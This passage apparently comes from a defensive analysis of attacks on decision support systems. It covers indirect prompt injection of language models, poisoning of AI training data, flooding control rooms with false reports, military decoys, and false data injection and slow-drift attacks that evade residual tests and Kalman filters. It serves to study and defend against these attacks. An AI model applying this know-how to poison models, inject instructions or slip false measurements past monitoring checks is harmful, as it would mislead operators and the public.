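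| Tampers with the language model at its supplier | Model poisoning, a supply chain attack | Mislead |
| Plants a falsehood and then exposes it | None | Destroy trust |

Indirect prompt injection works because a language model receives its instructions and its data through the same channel. Text in a post can therefore act as a command, for example to leave out certain sources or to carry out a long task before answering.

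The gaps in the middle column come from the taxonomy's scope. NIST covers attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning and leaves conventional attacks to other catalogues. An evasion attack on a camera makes the model misread a picture that a person would usually still read correctly, whereas an altered gauge reading gives a correctly working model a false number. A security team that checked its system only against the taxonomy could pass every item and still have no protection at the gateway. The team should also record the classes by name rather than by number, because NIST's web page for *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) lists an error on the page of the report where the numbered index of attacks begins.

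Privacy attacks can help an opponent prepare an attack that falsifies data, even though they falsify nothing themselves. An opponent who sends many queries to a model may learn how it is built and use that to work out which inputs will cause errors.

### How practical the attacks are

Writers disagree about how easy such attacks are, partly because they have different attacks in mind. The best-documented sceptical case is *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a study for the US Department of Defense by the research organisation RAND. In it, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues examined attempts to hide something from an algorithm and concluded that many of these attacks were impractical and that older methods were often cheaper and more effective.

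In their main field test, the team computed colourful patterns to disrupt three object-detection models, printed them, fixed them to a Jeep and filmed it with a drone from up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). Detection rates fell to nearly zero when the team inserted the patterns into the images digitally. The printed patterns also disrupted detection at low altitude, but above roughly 100 feet the camera could no longer resolve them. The attack had this limit even though the team had assumed an attacker with complete knowledge of the models. They estimated that the patterns would have to be at least as large as football fields to work at the distances from which military aircraft film.

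They added that even an attack that worked 99 per cent of the time would let the system identify the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds of video. That figure fits 30 frames a second with the attack's failures spread evenly. Neighbouring frames look much alike, so real failures would probably cluster, and the gaps between them could be longer.

The other tests gave similar results. Metal reflectors on vehicles lowered a radar-image model's accuracy score from 57 to 32 per cent, but retraining with reflectors in the pictures brought it back to 56. In the voice tests, crude attacks did more damage than a sophisticated one. A speaker-identification program was right 82 per cent of the time on clean recordings and 70 per cent after an attack that adds carefully computed static. Lowering the sampling rate cut its accuracy to 32 per cent. A 10 per cent reduction in the rate did noticeable damage, yet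 people could not hear it. The comparison favours the crude method, though, because the computed attack was designed to fool transcription programs. When the team used it on one of those, the program transcribed "we plan on retreating" as "continue forward".

Zhang and colleagues also measured how an attacker's knowledge of a model affects its accuracy under attack. A simple image classifier was right 73 per cent of the time on clean pictures. An attacker who knew everything about it cut that to 8 per cent, and one who had to guess both its design and its training data cut it to 18 per cent. Secrecy preserved ten percentage points of accuracy in this small test, so it helps but isn't enough on its own.

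The study has two limits that matter for decision support. It left decoys, which make a system detect something that isn't there, to later work. It also assumed that the attacker had to act on the physical world, because anyone who could alter the sensor data directly would already be inside the defender's network and could do more damage. But an attacker doesn't need network access to feed false reports to a control room that reads public posts, because those posts come from outside by design.

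The opposite case is material that a system learns from or looks up. Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, argues that poisoning often has a lower barrier to entry than a conventional cyber operation. If it is enough to leave corrupted material where future systems will probably collect it, the attacker doesn't need to break into anything. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and partners in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, puts the cost of gaining enough control over a large public image collection to poison it at roughly $1,000 in many cases, and at $60 in some.

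False data that is easy to insert won't necessarily affect a decision. Hershkovitz presents four main cases: a Microsoft chatbot that users corrupted in 2016, demonstrations with Wikipedia and a public image collection, a Russian-linked network that plants articles where language models may pick them up, and a study of blood thinner dosing. The cases show that false material can get in and that models can learn from it. None involves a poisoned decision support system that led a control room or a command to act wrongly.

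In the Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), US Army lawyer Aaron Conti argues that the United States should secretly corrupt the training data of rivals' military AI. He would do this under the law that governs covert action, which requires a formal finding by the president and notice to Congress. His argument is legal and strategic, and he reports no experiments. He thinks a compromised engineer on the other side offers the best chance of success, but calls this the most difficult and riskiest route. So an attacker who could poison public data for $60 may need an insider to reach a closed military training set.

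Conti claims only that corrupted training data would make misidentification more likely. He sees a benefit even if the rival finds out, because destroying commanders' trust in their software, the fourth aim, may make them hesitate or go back to slower methods. He also concedes that rivals could respond in kind and that the United States is particularly exposed because it relies on open-source, commercial and foreign data. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target* also objects that militaries increasingly mix their own data with commercial and public sources, so corrupting data to fool a targeting system may also harm civilians and cause economic losses.

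In their official guidance, NSA and its partners suggest that a slow decline in a model's performance more likely comes from natural changes in the data, and an abrupt one from an attack. That may be true in most cases, but Conti recommends small, cumulative distortions because they are harder to detect. Someone following the guidance would attribute the effects of those distortions to natural changes.

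Two recent studies are mostly about consequences. RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), which its European branch published on 29 September, examines how attacks that disrupt, deny or manipulate AI in armed forces and critical infrastructure could affect escalation, trust and the ability to tell who was responsible. It predicts that the consequences will grow as reliance on AI grows. This is compatible with the 2022 finding, since an attack that is hard to carry out can still do great damage if it succeeds. The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* has the widest scope, from stolen models and poisoned training data to spoofed sensors and cut cables. It reports no fundamentally new kind of vulnerability compared with existing cyber risks, and describes people as the most vulnerable element. The study is based on interviews, a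 workshop and scenarios, so it is evidence of what experts expect rather than what attackers have achieved.

The Jeep result applies only partly to the control room's cameras. The patterns failed because the attacker couldn't control the drone's distance and angle. That obstacle doesn't exist for a bridge camera, which views the same painted marks from the same position every day. The other half of the finding still applies, because an attacker can move a mark with ordinary paint and doesn't need a computed pattern.

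### Proving where data comes from

There may not be time before the deadline to check whether a claim is true, but checking its origin can take milliseconds if somebody has set up the means beforehand.

The basic tool is the digital signature. A sender holds a private key and publishes a matching public key. The sender's device first computes a hash of the message m, a short fingerprint H(m) that comes out completely different if a single character changes. It then combines the hash with the private key to make the signature s:

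s = Sign(private key, H(m)).

The receiver checks the signature s with a second calculation, which uses the public key and the hash of the message as it arrived. If the check passes, the holder of the private key signed exactly this message. Each message m sent to the control room should contain the gauge's number, the time and a running count as well as the water level. Otherwise an opponent could record a signed reading on a dry day and send it again during a flood.

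NSA and its partners recommend signatures for data sets too. The owner signs the original version, and whoever makes a later change signs the revision. For collections of mainly web links, they advise the publisher to attach a hash to each item so that users can discard any item that has since changed. The hashes protect against someone who buys an expired web address and swaps the pictures, but not against a picture that was already false when the publisher first listed it.

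Content credentials apply the same idea to photographs, video and sound. The standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies. A camera or editing program that follows it attaches a signed record of how the file was made and edited. The record includes a hash of the content, which no longer matches if somebody alters the content without recording the change. But the record is easy to lose, because a screenshot doesn't carry it and many platforms drop such data when they compress an upload.

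Another approach is to mark machine-made items instead of genuine ones by embedding a hidden watermark in whatever an AI model generates. NIST reports that no watermarking technique works under all circumstances and that attacks on watermarks often succeed. An opponent can also use a generator that doesn't add watermarks.

Data changes on its way through a system, so the proof has to cover the processing as well. NSA and its partners recommend a signed ledger to which staff and programs can only add. A common way to build one is to include in each entry a hash of everything before it:

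hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ eₙ),

where eₙ is the new entry and ‖ means that the two pieces stand one after the other. Anyone who rewrites an old entry changes its hash and all the later ones, and a colleague who has kept a copy of the latest hash will notice.

The guidance deals mostly with training data, but a ledger would be at least as useful for the control room's summaries. If the program recorded which posts went into each summary, the officer could open the line about "several residents" and see whether it was based on five independent posts or on one that four people had copied. In the Chinese ship case, a ledger would have shown that a chatbot had identified the cargo, provided that the software, not the analyst, made the entry.

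### Satellites, ships and aircraft

Civilian satellite navigation signals originally carried no proof of origin, and adding it has been slow. Europe's Galileo system now offers it through a service called Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA). The satellites can spare only about 20 bits a second for this service, far too few to sign everything, so they send a short code computed from the navigation data and a secret key, then publish the key about half a minute later. The receiver stores the data and the code, waits for the key, and repeats the calculation to check the code. A forger can't use the published key to fake a signal, because receivers reject codes made with that key if they arrive after its release.

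The keys form a chain in which each one hashes to the key published before it:

Kₙ₋₁ = H(Kₙ).

A receiver can check a new key by hashing it and comparing the result with the old key, but nobody can reverse the hash to find the next key. An ordinary digital signature authenticates the start of the chain. The receiver must already know the time to within about half a minute. If its clock is further behind, it might accept a forged code made with a key that is already public.

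OSNMA has been in regular operation since its initial service started on 24 July 2025, following a public test phase that began on 15 November 2021, according to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA)*. The trade magazine Inside GNSS describes Galileo as the first civilian system with cryptographically authenticated navigation data, and reports that by early 2026 attention had moved from the rollout to getting manufacturers and operators to use OSNMA. Only receivers that perform the check benefit from it. The Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* announces an extension to more of Galileo's data and to GPS navigation data.

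OSNMA, Galileo's authentication service, authenticates the orbit and clock data that each satellite broadcasts. But a receiver finds its position from the time each signal takes to arrive, which OSNMA doesn't authenticate. An opponent who delays one satellite's signal by a microsecond adds 300 metres to the measured distance without changing the data. *Galileo to be the first GNSS in the world to offer authentication* (2025), apparently a copy of the official launch announcement, says that OSNMA makes spoofing significantly harder but doesn't prevent it.

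A separate Galileo service protects the signal itself by encrypting the code pattern that receivers use to measure distance. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway* explains that users receive files with pieces of the pattern, locked with keys that OSNMA publishes only later. An opponent who doesn't know the pattern can't imitate it in advance. Internal testing began on 3 December 2025, and the plan was to encrypt this signal on all Galileo satellites during 2026.

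Ordinary ship and aircraft broadcasts have no comparable protection. Ships report their identity, position and course by radio through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), and aircraft do so through Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast (ADS-B). Engineers designed both so that strangers could see one another and avoid collisions without prior arrangement. The messages include a checksum, a number that reveals transmission errors, but anyone can calculate a valid checksum for a forged message.

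Adding signatures would be difficult because the messages are tiny. A common type of signature has 512 bits, which is about three times the length of an AIS position report (168 bits) and nine times the data that fits in an ADS-B message (56 bits). ADS-B already shares a crowded frequency. Every receiver would also need a trustworthy list of public keys for the world's ships or aircraft, and owners would have to replace or update their equipment over many years.

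During those years, a signature could make a report more credible, but captains couldn't safely ignore an unsigned one, since it might come from a real ship on a collision course. In the inventory, the entry under "who can write to it" is "anyone with a suitable transmitter."

### What a valid signature leaves open

An AIS unit that signed its messages could still send false ones, because it would sign whatever name and destination the crew typed in. If an opponent spoofs the satellite signals that a ship receives, its unit will also put a valid signature on a false position, which could mislead the ship's allies without anyone on board knowing.

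An opponent can also replay a genuine signal. A timestamp and a running count in the signed message expose the repeat of an old gauge reading, but they work less well for navigation. A device can pick up the satellites' signals at one place and immediately rebroadcast them at another. A receiver that locks on to the rebroadcast calculates the position of the device's receiving antenna, and the delay can be so short that all the OSNMA checks succeed. This is a greater risk to a rescue helicopter or a ship in a narrow channel than to the control room, whose gauges don't move and need the time only to the nearest few seconds.

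Keys can be stolen, and a thief's signatures are as valid as the owner's. The river gauges stand unattended in metal boxes, so it is important to give each one its own key. If all twelve shared a key, one break-in would be enough to imitate all of them. Cancelling a key stops the thief but also blocks the real gauge's readings until someone installs a new key, which may not be possible on the night of a flood. An opponent who wants to destroy trust could publish the stolen key instead of using it, which would make every recent reading signed with it suspect.

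Signature checks can also fail for innocent reasons, such as an expired certificate or a clock that has drifted. If the software deletes every reading that fails the check, an expired certificate could cut off the river readings as completely as jamming would. It is safer to keep these readings on the display, clearly marked, and let them support a decision but not trigger one alone.

Even a flawless provenance chain proves little about whether the scene in a photograph is real. Content credentials can show that a certain camera took a picture at a certain time and that nobody edited it afterwards. But a camera that signs its pictures could have photographed an inflatable decoy tank or a fake image on a screen. According to the definition of content credentials that NSA and its partners quote, the metadata alone can't show whether the content is true.

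Most honest public reports carry no proof of where they came from, so the lack of proof is only weak evidence that a report is false. Suppose, with invented figures, that 3 per cent of genuine flood photographs and no false ones have valid credentials. If half of all incoming photographs are genuine, the chance that one without credentials is genuine is 0.97/(0.97 + 1), or about 49 per cent, which is less than one percentage point lower than before the check. A filter that accepted only photographs with credentials would exclude the fakes, but it would also exclude 97 of every 100 genuine photographs, possibly including the only one of a breach in the flood defences.

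The control room has to find out where unsigned reports came from in other ways. The app may hold a registered address, and the telephone network can give an emergency caller's rough position. Neither is proof, since people register false addresses and callers can fake their number. But if a report came by telephone, a call-taker can ring the number back and ask whoever answers what they can see.

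## Flooding: more data than can be checked in time

Calling someone back to check their report takes about a minute, which is practical for five reports but not for five hundred. Flooding exploits this limit. The attack can work even if nobody believes any of the false reports, because opening and dismissing each one delays the genuine reports behind it.

### One checker and a few false reports (invented example)

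Suppose one call-taker in the flood control room checks public reports in the order they arrive, while her colleague answers emergency calls. Genuine reports arrive at random times, 50 an hour on average. A check takes one minute on average, so she can clear 60 an hour. The checking times follow an exponential distribution, with many short checks and a few long ones.

Call λ the number of reports that arrive per hour and μ the number she can clear. As long as λ is smaller than μ, the mean time from a report's arrival to its clearance, in hours, is

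W = 1 / (μ − λ),

and the share of reports that take longer than t hours is

P(T > t) = e^(−(μ − λ)t).

Without an attack, μ − λ is 10 per hour, so the mean time is six minutes, and 8 per cent of reports take over 15 minutes. The table shows the effect of adding false reports that take as long to check as genuine ones.

| False reports an hour | Share of time the checker is busy | Mean time to clearance | Reports that take over 15 minutes |
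|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83% | 6 minutes | 8% |
| 5 | 92% | 12 minutes | 29% |
| 8 | 97% | 30 minutes | 61% |
| 9 | 98% | 60 minutes | 78% |
| 10 or more | 100% | Grows without limit | Approaches 100% |

Eight false reports an hour are only 14 per cent of the traffic, but they make the mean delay five times as long because they use up most of the desk's spare capacity of ten reports an hour. The checker's ten idle minutes in every hour keep the queue short, though a manager may see them as a sign of overstaffing.

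These are long-run averages, and a queue this close to its limit grows slowly. Starting from a normal night, eight false reports an hour would take more than a day to bring the mean close to 30 minutes. An opponent who wanted a faster effect would send a burst. Thirty false reports at 02:00 would delay the next report by about half an hour, past the officer's 02:30 deadline. The backlog would then take about three hours to clear.

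The exact distribution of checking times matters less than how long a false report takes to refute. If every check took exactly one minute, the mean time from a report's arrival to the end of its check would be 3.5 minutes without the attack and 15.5 minutes with eight false reports an hour, but the queue would still grow without limit at ten. Genuine reports take up 50 minutes of every hour, so two false ones that take five minutes each, perhaps because they name a real street and a plausible neighbour, use up the rest.

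### Exhausting software and staff together

Analysts can have more data than they can check even when no opponent is flooding them. In *Drowning In Data* (2026), an opinion piece in Small Wars Journal, former US Army intelligence analyst Jared Martin argues that American agencies already collect far more than their staff can analyse. He wants AI to screen most of this data and pass on only cases above a preset threshold, though he concedes that opponents can manipulate such systems.

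An opponent can also use up a team's computing resources and its human attention at the same time, so that the team can't decide properly or in time. Tag, van Berkel and colleagues introduced this idea in *DDoD* (2022) under the name "dual denial of decision".

The computing half builds on sponge attacks, which use inputs that make a model do an unusually large amount of computing. A short message can do this to a language model by prompting a very long answer. Even if the answer is correct, the requests queued behind it have to wait. Limiting the number of messages does little against these attacks because a few are enough, just as two slow reports an hour were enough to fill the checker's time.

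A human checker reviews the items that the software passes on. Suppose, with invented figures, that the software receives 1,000 reports an hour and passes the doubtful 5 per cent to the checker. She gets 50 an hour and can keep up. If an opponent words enough reports ambiguously to raise that share to 6 per cent, she gets 60, falls behind, and her queue grows without limit. The software's accuracy would hardly change, so a test of the model alone could miss the problem. If a sponge attack slows the software at the same time, staff may have to sort the raw reports by hand when they have least time for it.

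Tag and colleagues propose the attack as a concept, without an experiment, and their civilian cases are hypothetical. Three years later, *Position* (2025), a paper on attacks against people who use AI to make decisions, still found that researchers had paid little attention to how attackers could exploit human behaviour. The combined attack is plausible but poorly tested, and there is better evidence on floods that overload one side.

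### Fake users and hijacked phones

In 2014 two students at the Technion in Israel showed how easily one person can pose as a crowd. They wrote a program that registered thousands of fake users of the navigation app Waze and had them report positions in a traffic jam. The app then showed a jam that didn't exist and steered real drivers around it. This was only a demonstration, but it worked on the live service because Waze used the number of users as evidence of a jam, and fake users were easy to create.

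Requiring genuine identities doesn't prevent a flood either. In October 2016 a teenager in Arizona published a web link that made iPhones repeatedly dial the emergency number 911. According to the Maricopa County sheriff's office, police in the town of Surprise received more than a hundred hang-up calls within minutes. The phones belonged to real people, most of whom presumably didn't know what the link would do. Hang-up calls take up dispatchers' time because they normally have to ring back in case someone is in danger and unable to speak.

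### Decoys in two wars

Armed forces flood sensors with objects. A well-known recent example is Iran's dummy missile launchers, which the New York Times described on 3 April 2026 in an article summarised in The Zambian Observer's *U.S. Intelligence*. US analysts were unsure how many of the launchers that had apparently been hit were real. Officials admitted that prewar estimates were also imprecise, according to Daily News Egypt's *Iran rehabilitates missile sites within hours of strikes, US intelligence says*. The number of launchers left is the number at the start minus the number destroyed, so it is subject to the errors in both.

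A few decoys can considerably change an estimate of how many launchers survive. Israel said in March that it had destroyed or disabled about 60 per cent of an estimated 470 launchers, according to a Times of Israel report reproduced in QOSHE's *Iran said restoring bombed missile bunkers within hours after being struck*. That is 282 launchers, which leaves 188, or 40 per cent. If one in six of the 282 had been a dummy, 235 would have remained, or half, which is what US intelligence estimated in April. Decoys may not have caused the difference, since crews could also have dug out launchers that Israel had counted as disabled.

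Analysts can avoid some of the problem by counting launches, since a dummy can't fire. But a low count is also ambiguous. QOSHE quotes a White House spokeswoman's claim that Iranian missile and drone attacks were down by around 90 per cent, but it also quotes US officials who thought Iran was holding launchers back for later. In May, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported new assessments suggesting that President Trump and his military advisers had overestimated the damage US forces could do to the missile sites. The Pentagon called the April reports of intact launchers "completely wrong". Most outlets that described the decoys in April were repeating the New York Times, including The Week in *Iran repairs bombed missile launchers, silos in just hours?* (2026).

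The figures from Ukraine are much better, because its air force publishes counts. *Ukrainian Air Force reveals tactics of Russian drone attacks on Ukraine* (Romanenko, 2025) reports that the air force's spokesman, Yurii Ihnat, said in February 2025 that usually half of the drones in a Russian attack were decoys meant to drain air defences. The share was lower in December, for which *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (Anokhin, 2026) counts 5,131 drones, 3,065 of them strike drones and the other 40 per cent decoys. The Konrad Adenauer Foundation gives 38 per cent for the same month, and for February 2026 it reports 5,059 drones, about 63 per cent of them armed Shahed types and the rest largely decoys. The two December counts are probably not independent, because their totals are identical and the foundation says it uses the air force's reports.

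A Gerbera decoy costs $2,000 to $3,000 and a Shahed $50,000 to $70,000, according to Frontliner's *Over 8,000 drones a month*. Russia can therefore launch at least 16 decoys for the price of one Shahed. Frontliner also reports that Ukrainian air defences can't tell the two apart. Even if they could, they couldn't safely ignore the decoys, because some carry explosives, as Ihnat pointed out in Ukrinform's *Russians use about 60% of Shahed drones, 40% of decoy drones*.

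Mass drone attacks have not overwhelmed Ukraine's defences. In May 2026 Russia launched a record 7,503 long-range drones, and Ukraine intercepted 91.5 per cent of them, up from 81 per cent in December. Welsch, in *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XVII*, concludes that saturation attacks have so far achieved no more than smaller, dispersed ones. The interception rate includes decoys, so the number of places hit is a better measure. That number fell from 979 in October 2025 to 458 in May. Welsch attributes the improvement to better coordination and new interceptor drones. A commander quoted in Romanenko's *Interceptor drones down one in three Russian drones* (2026) said that by the end of the winter these interceptors accounted for about 30 per cent of the drones Ukraine destroyed.

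In the queue model, Ukraine raised the service rate, μ. The invented control room could do the same by adding a second checker of equal speed, which would cut the mean time from 30 minutes to 1.3 and raise the breaking point from ten false reports an hour to 70. But extra staff won't be enough by themselves, because 60 additional posts cost an opponent nothing, whereas each additional decoy costs Russia at least $2,000.

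Flooding can also lead people to ignore alarms, even with very few drones. Welsch relays Ukrainian reports that Russia tries to keep air-raid alerts running around the clock in the Kharkiv region by sending one or two drones at a time. If every alert requires people to shelter but hardly any ends in a strike nearby, someone who ignores the sirens will nearly always be safe, but will be exposed when a strike does come. Better filtering of false alarms wouldn't help, because a real drone sets off each alert. Shorter alerts for smaller areas might help, but they could fail to warn people if a drone changes course.

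### Painted aircraft and balloon tanks

Early in the Iran war, a fake image spread online that seemed to show Israeli and US strikes on aircraft that Iran had merely painted on the ground. Dawn reported that AFP had found an invisible Google AI watermark in the image and that the coordinates printed on it were gibberish. In a separate check on 11 March, *Old videos and AI fakes cloud Middle East conflict* (Summers, 2026) found the same kind of watermark in an image of painted fighter jets. Fact Crescendo's *Iran Did Not Confirm Painted Aircraft Decoys in Viral “Satellite” Images* reported that no Iranian authority had confirmed the images, contrary to some posts.

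A related claim, that Israel bombed a painting of a helicopter, remains unresolved. On 4 March the Israeli military posted infrared footage of a strike on what it called an Mi-17 helicopter, and viewers objected that the rotor blades looked untouched after the explosion. Others answered that a painting could hardly produce the heat pattern and cool shadows in the video. NDTV's *Did Israel Bomb A Helicopter Painting?* presents both views without settling the question. The fake satellite images neither show that Iran paints decoys nor rule it out.

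The National (2026) found a similar mixture in posts about inflatable Iranian tanks, supposedly from a stock of 900,000. The videos are AI fakes, but armies have used inflatable tanks since the Second World War. In the same article, Jeremy Binnie of the defence intelligence company Janes said that an AI-made picture of a damaged American naval base in Bahrain had matched the real damage almost exactly. An analyst who discarded every AI-made image would have lost a true report, or at least a reason to look for one. Binnie added that the US government had effectively told satellite companies to withhold images of the conflict, which removed a main means of checking claims while their number rose.

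Anyone estimating how many aircraft Iran has left faces a flood of fakes in addition to the physical decoys. They have to check each viral image of a decoy before using it as evidence.

### What each defence costs

Defences against flooding mostly work by delaying some reports or leaving them unread, and one of those may be the report that matters. The danger is greatest in a disaster. Suppose the embankment in the invented town really breaks and honest reports jump from 50 to 200 an hour. The checker falls behind by 140 reports an hour even though no opponent is involved, and a program that only counts reports cannot distinguish this surge from an attack.

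A rate limit caps how many reports one account, phone or network address may send in a given time. It is easy to set up and stops a careless attacker, but not one with a thousand accounts. It can also block a warden reporting for a whole street, or a district whose phones share one network address. A cap on total intake keeps any flood from overwhelming the checker, but during the surge it would turn away 140 of the 200 honest reports an hour.

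Charging for reports makes false ones expensive, but a fee high enough to deter an opponent also deters residents. In the invented inventory, the cheapest way to turn the display red cost €800. A burst of 30 false reports would cost more than that only if each carried a fee of about €27, which few residents would pay to report a flood. An identity check, such as a confirmed phone number, mostly burdens people who want many accounts. However, it still excludes visitors and anyone whose phone the flood has damaged, and it wouldn't have stopped the hijacked phones in Arizona. The town could ask residents to register in the dry season and put unregistered reports in a slower queue rather than reject them.

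Software can also group near-duplicates, so that 200 reports become perhaps 20 groups and the checker opens one report from each. But it may merge reports of different events. "Water over the wall by the mill" and "water through the wall by the mill" differ by one word, and the second may mean a breach. An opponent can exploit this by posting an easily refuted false version of a genuine report, so that the checker dismisses both when closing the group. It is safer to reopen a group whenever a report adds a new place, time or photograph. Grouping also keeps fifty copies from being mistaken for fifty witnesses or skewing a model's summary, although an opponent can try to avoid grouping by having a language model reword each copy.

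Checking the most consequential reports first, instead of in order of arrival, costs little and greatly shortens the wait for urgent reports. Suppose that ten of the 50 genuine reports an hour concern the embankment and the checker always takes those first, while eight false reports an hour arrive about other things. Embankment reports then clear in about two minutes on average and the others in 36, compared with 30 for all reports in arrival order. An opponent can claim a breach in every false report, but would need 50 an hour to make the urgent queue grow without limit, whereas ten would be enough if reports were checked in arrival order. The sorting is the weak point, because a person or program has to judge a report's importance before anyone has checked it. A resident who writes that the cellar smells of river may have noticed the first sign of a breach, but the report would go to the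 back of the queue.

Checking a random sample of reports can show roughly how many are false, but it is unlikely to find one particular report. Suppose 300 reports are waiting and the checker can open 30 of them, chosen at random, in half an hour. If 24 are false, then about 80 per cent of all 300 are probably false, give or take 14 percentage points. That is enough for the officer to conclude that someone is flooding her, and an opponent can't predict which reports will be checked. But if only one of the 300 describes the real breach, the chance of finding it this way is one in ten.

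The last option is to reserve capacity for authenticated sources, such as fire crews and the lock-keeper. If the checker reserves 20 of her 60 checks an hour for them, only 40 remain for the 50 reports the public sends each hour, so the public queue grows without limit even without an attack. A better approach is to check authenticated reports first and public reports whenever no authenticated ones are waiting. However, reports sent from a stolen login would also be checked first, and the first person to see a breach may well be a neighbour without a login.

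In all of these cases, postponing a report is safer than deleting it. The software can keep everything it sets aside, searchable by street, and show the officer how many reports are unread and how old the oldest one is. If 140 are unread, she knows that the street behind the mill may be flooded even though she has seen no report from it.

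## False measurements in sensor and positioning data

Nobody can question a river gauge or a satellite receiver the way a call-taker can question a resident, so software checks whether their readings are consistent with other readings and the laws of physics. This catches most faults and clumsy falsifications, but an opponent who knows how the readings should fit together can falsify them in a way that passes these checks.

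### Three gauges and a residual test (invented example)

Suppose three gauges stand side by side and each reads 300 cm, with a typical error σ of 10 cm. The software takes their mean as the water level. If someone raises one reading by 60 cm, the mean becomes 320 cm and the residuals are −20, −20 and +40 cm. A common test divides each residual r by the typical error and adds up the squares:

L = Σ (r/σ)² = (−2)² + (−2)² + 4² = 24.

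If no reading is falsified and the noise is normally distributed, L follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom (three readings minus one estimated level) and exceeds 5.99 one time in twenty. A value of 24 therefore sets off an alarm. The software can then drop the gauge with the largest residual and average the other two, which gives 300 cm again.

If someone raises the readings of two gauges by 60 cm, the mean is 340 cm and the residuals are −40, +20 and +20. L is again 24 and the alarm goes off, but the untampered gauge now has the largest residual. The software drops that gauge and is left with two false readings that agree on 360 cm.

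Raising all three readings gives a mean of 360 cm and residuals of zero, so L is zero. The false readings therefore score better on this test than genuine ones, which always scatter a little.

The test can also miss small errors. Without noise, an attacker could raise one gauge's reading by up to 30 cm before L reaches 5.99, and this would raise the mean by 10 cm.

### False data that fits the model

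A power grid's control centre solves the same problem with many more unknowns. The state x is a list of n numbers, mostly voltage angles, which determine how power flows, and m meters supply the readings z. In a simplified linear model,

z = Hx + e,

where e stands for the meters' errors and the matrix H describes how each reading depends on the state. H follows from which lines connect which substations and from the lines' electrical properties. For the three gauges, x is a single water level and H is a column of three ones. The state estimator computes the estimate x̂ that best fits the readings, giving accurate meters more weight. It raises an alarm if the length of the residual vector, ‖z − Hx̂‖, exceeds a threshold.

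Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, described a blind spot in this test. Suppose an attacker adds the vector Hc to the readings, where c is any error the attacker wants in the estimate. The best fit to the new readings is x̂ + c, so the residual is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂,

exactly what it was before the attack. In the gauge example, c is 60 and Hc is (60, 60, 60). The test only checks whether the readings fit some possible state of the grid. These readings do fit one, but it isn't the state the grid is in.

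According to the journal version (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2011), the attacker must know H, which changes often because of maintenance and equipment failures, and which normally only the power companies' control centres have. The attacker must also alter the right meters, or their readings on the way to the control centre, and many meters are in protected substations. Computing the false values is easier. In one simulation, an ordinary PC took about a tenth of a second to find a set that required altering no more than four meters.

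An attacker can need only a few meters because each reading depends on only a few parts of the grid. For example, three lines might meet at a substation, with a flow meter at both ends of each line and another meter at every substation for the power that enters or leaves there. Falsifying that substation's voltage angle means changing six flow readings and four substation readings, ten in all. In Liu and colleagues' simulation of a standard test grid with 300 connection points and 1,122 meters, ten meters were enough in most cases to put a chosen error into one state variable. An attacker who can't choose which meters to falsify is certain to succeed only with more than m − n of them, which means all three gauges in the invented example and over 800 meters in the test grid.

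Liu and colleagues expect false values computed from the linear model to have less effect on large grids, where the model is a poor approximation. They add that experienced operators may notice something odd that the software missed.

Protecting a group of meters from tampering blocks the attack if those meters alone are enough to determine the whole state. The false vector Hc must be zero for every protected meter, and only c = 0 achieves that. For the three gauges, protecting one is enough, because raising only the other two sets off the alarm. A grid needs at least as many protected meters as unknowns, roughly 300 of the 1,122 in the test grid, and they have to be in the right places.

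The protection has to cover both the sensor and the message it sends. The software also needs a record of which sensors are protected. Otherwise, it might discard a protected sensor because its readings differ from the others.

In the invented control room example, the twelve gauges stand at different points along the river, so adding 60 cm to all their readings might produce a pattern that doesn't fit the forecasting model. An attacker with the stolen gateway login would have to imitate a flood wave passing each gauge in turn, and could copy the pattern from published records of an earlier flood. The camera pictures can serve as the protected measurements if they don't pass through that gateway and there is enough light to see the painted marks.

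### Slow drift

The three gauges give one estimate for one moment. A ship or a rising river needs a new estimate every few seconds or minutes, and many systems compute it with a Kalman filter. The filter predicts the current state from the previous estimate and a model of how things move, then shifts that prediction part of the way towards the next measurement. For a single number such as a water level, the share of the difference it adds is

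K = P / (P + R),

where P is the variance of the prediction and R the variance of the measurement. If the prediction is uncertain, the estimate follows the measurement closely. If the prediction is precise, the estimate hardly moves.

Most filters test each measurement before using it. They reject it if r²/(P + R) is above a limit, where r is the residual (the difference between the measurement and the prediction), P is the variance of the prediction, and R is the variance of the measurement noise. The usual limit is 3.841, which one in twenty genuine measurements exceeds.

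Suppose, with invented figures, that the filter for one gauge predicts no change in the water level, with the prediction variance P steady at 25 cm² and the measurement variance R at 100 cm². The gain K is then 0.2, and the filter accepts any reading within 22 cm of its prediction. It rejects a false jump of 60 cm but accepts a reading 20 cm too high, which raises the estimate by 4 cm. The next prediction starts from the raised level, so the next false reading can be 4 cm higher. With a false reading every five minutes, the estimate rises by 48 cm in an hour without an alarm.

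This attack is called slow drift, and a patient attacker can stay much further below the limit. To fake a rise of 15 cm an hour, each reading needs to be only about 6 cm above the prediction. The attacker can hide a real rise from this filter with no deviation at all by repeating the same reading, which keeps the residual at zero.

Adding up successive residuals helps detect false measurements. Residuals from genuine measurements are positive about as often as negative, so a long run of one sign is suspicious. But such a run takes time to build up, and a real change that the model didn't expect produces the same pattern.

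The filter is most vulnerable to false readings after a gap in the data, because the prediction becomes less certain while no readings arrive. If P grows to 400 cm², then K is 0.8 and the filter accepts readings up to 44 cm from the prediction, so a single false reading can move the estimate by 35 cm. The first readings after an outage, including one caused by jamming, therefore deserve a separate check.

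### When one false sensor takes over

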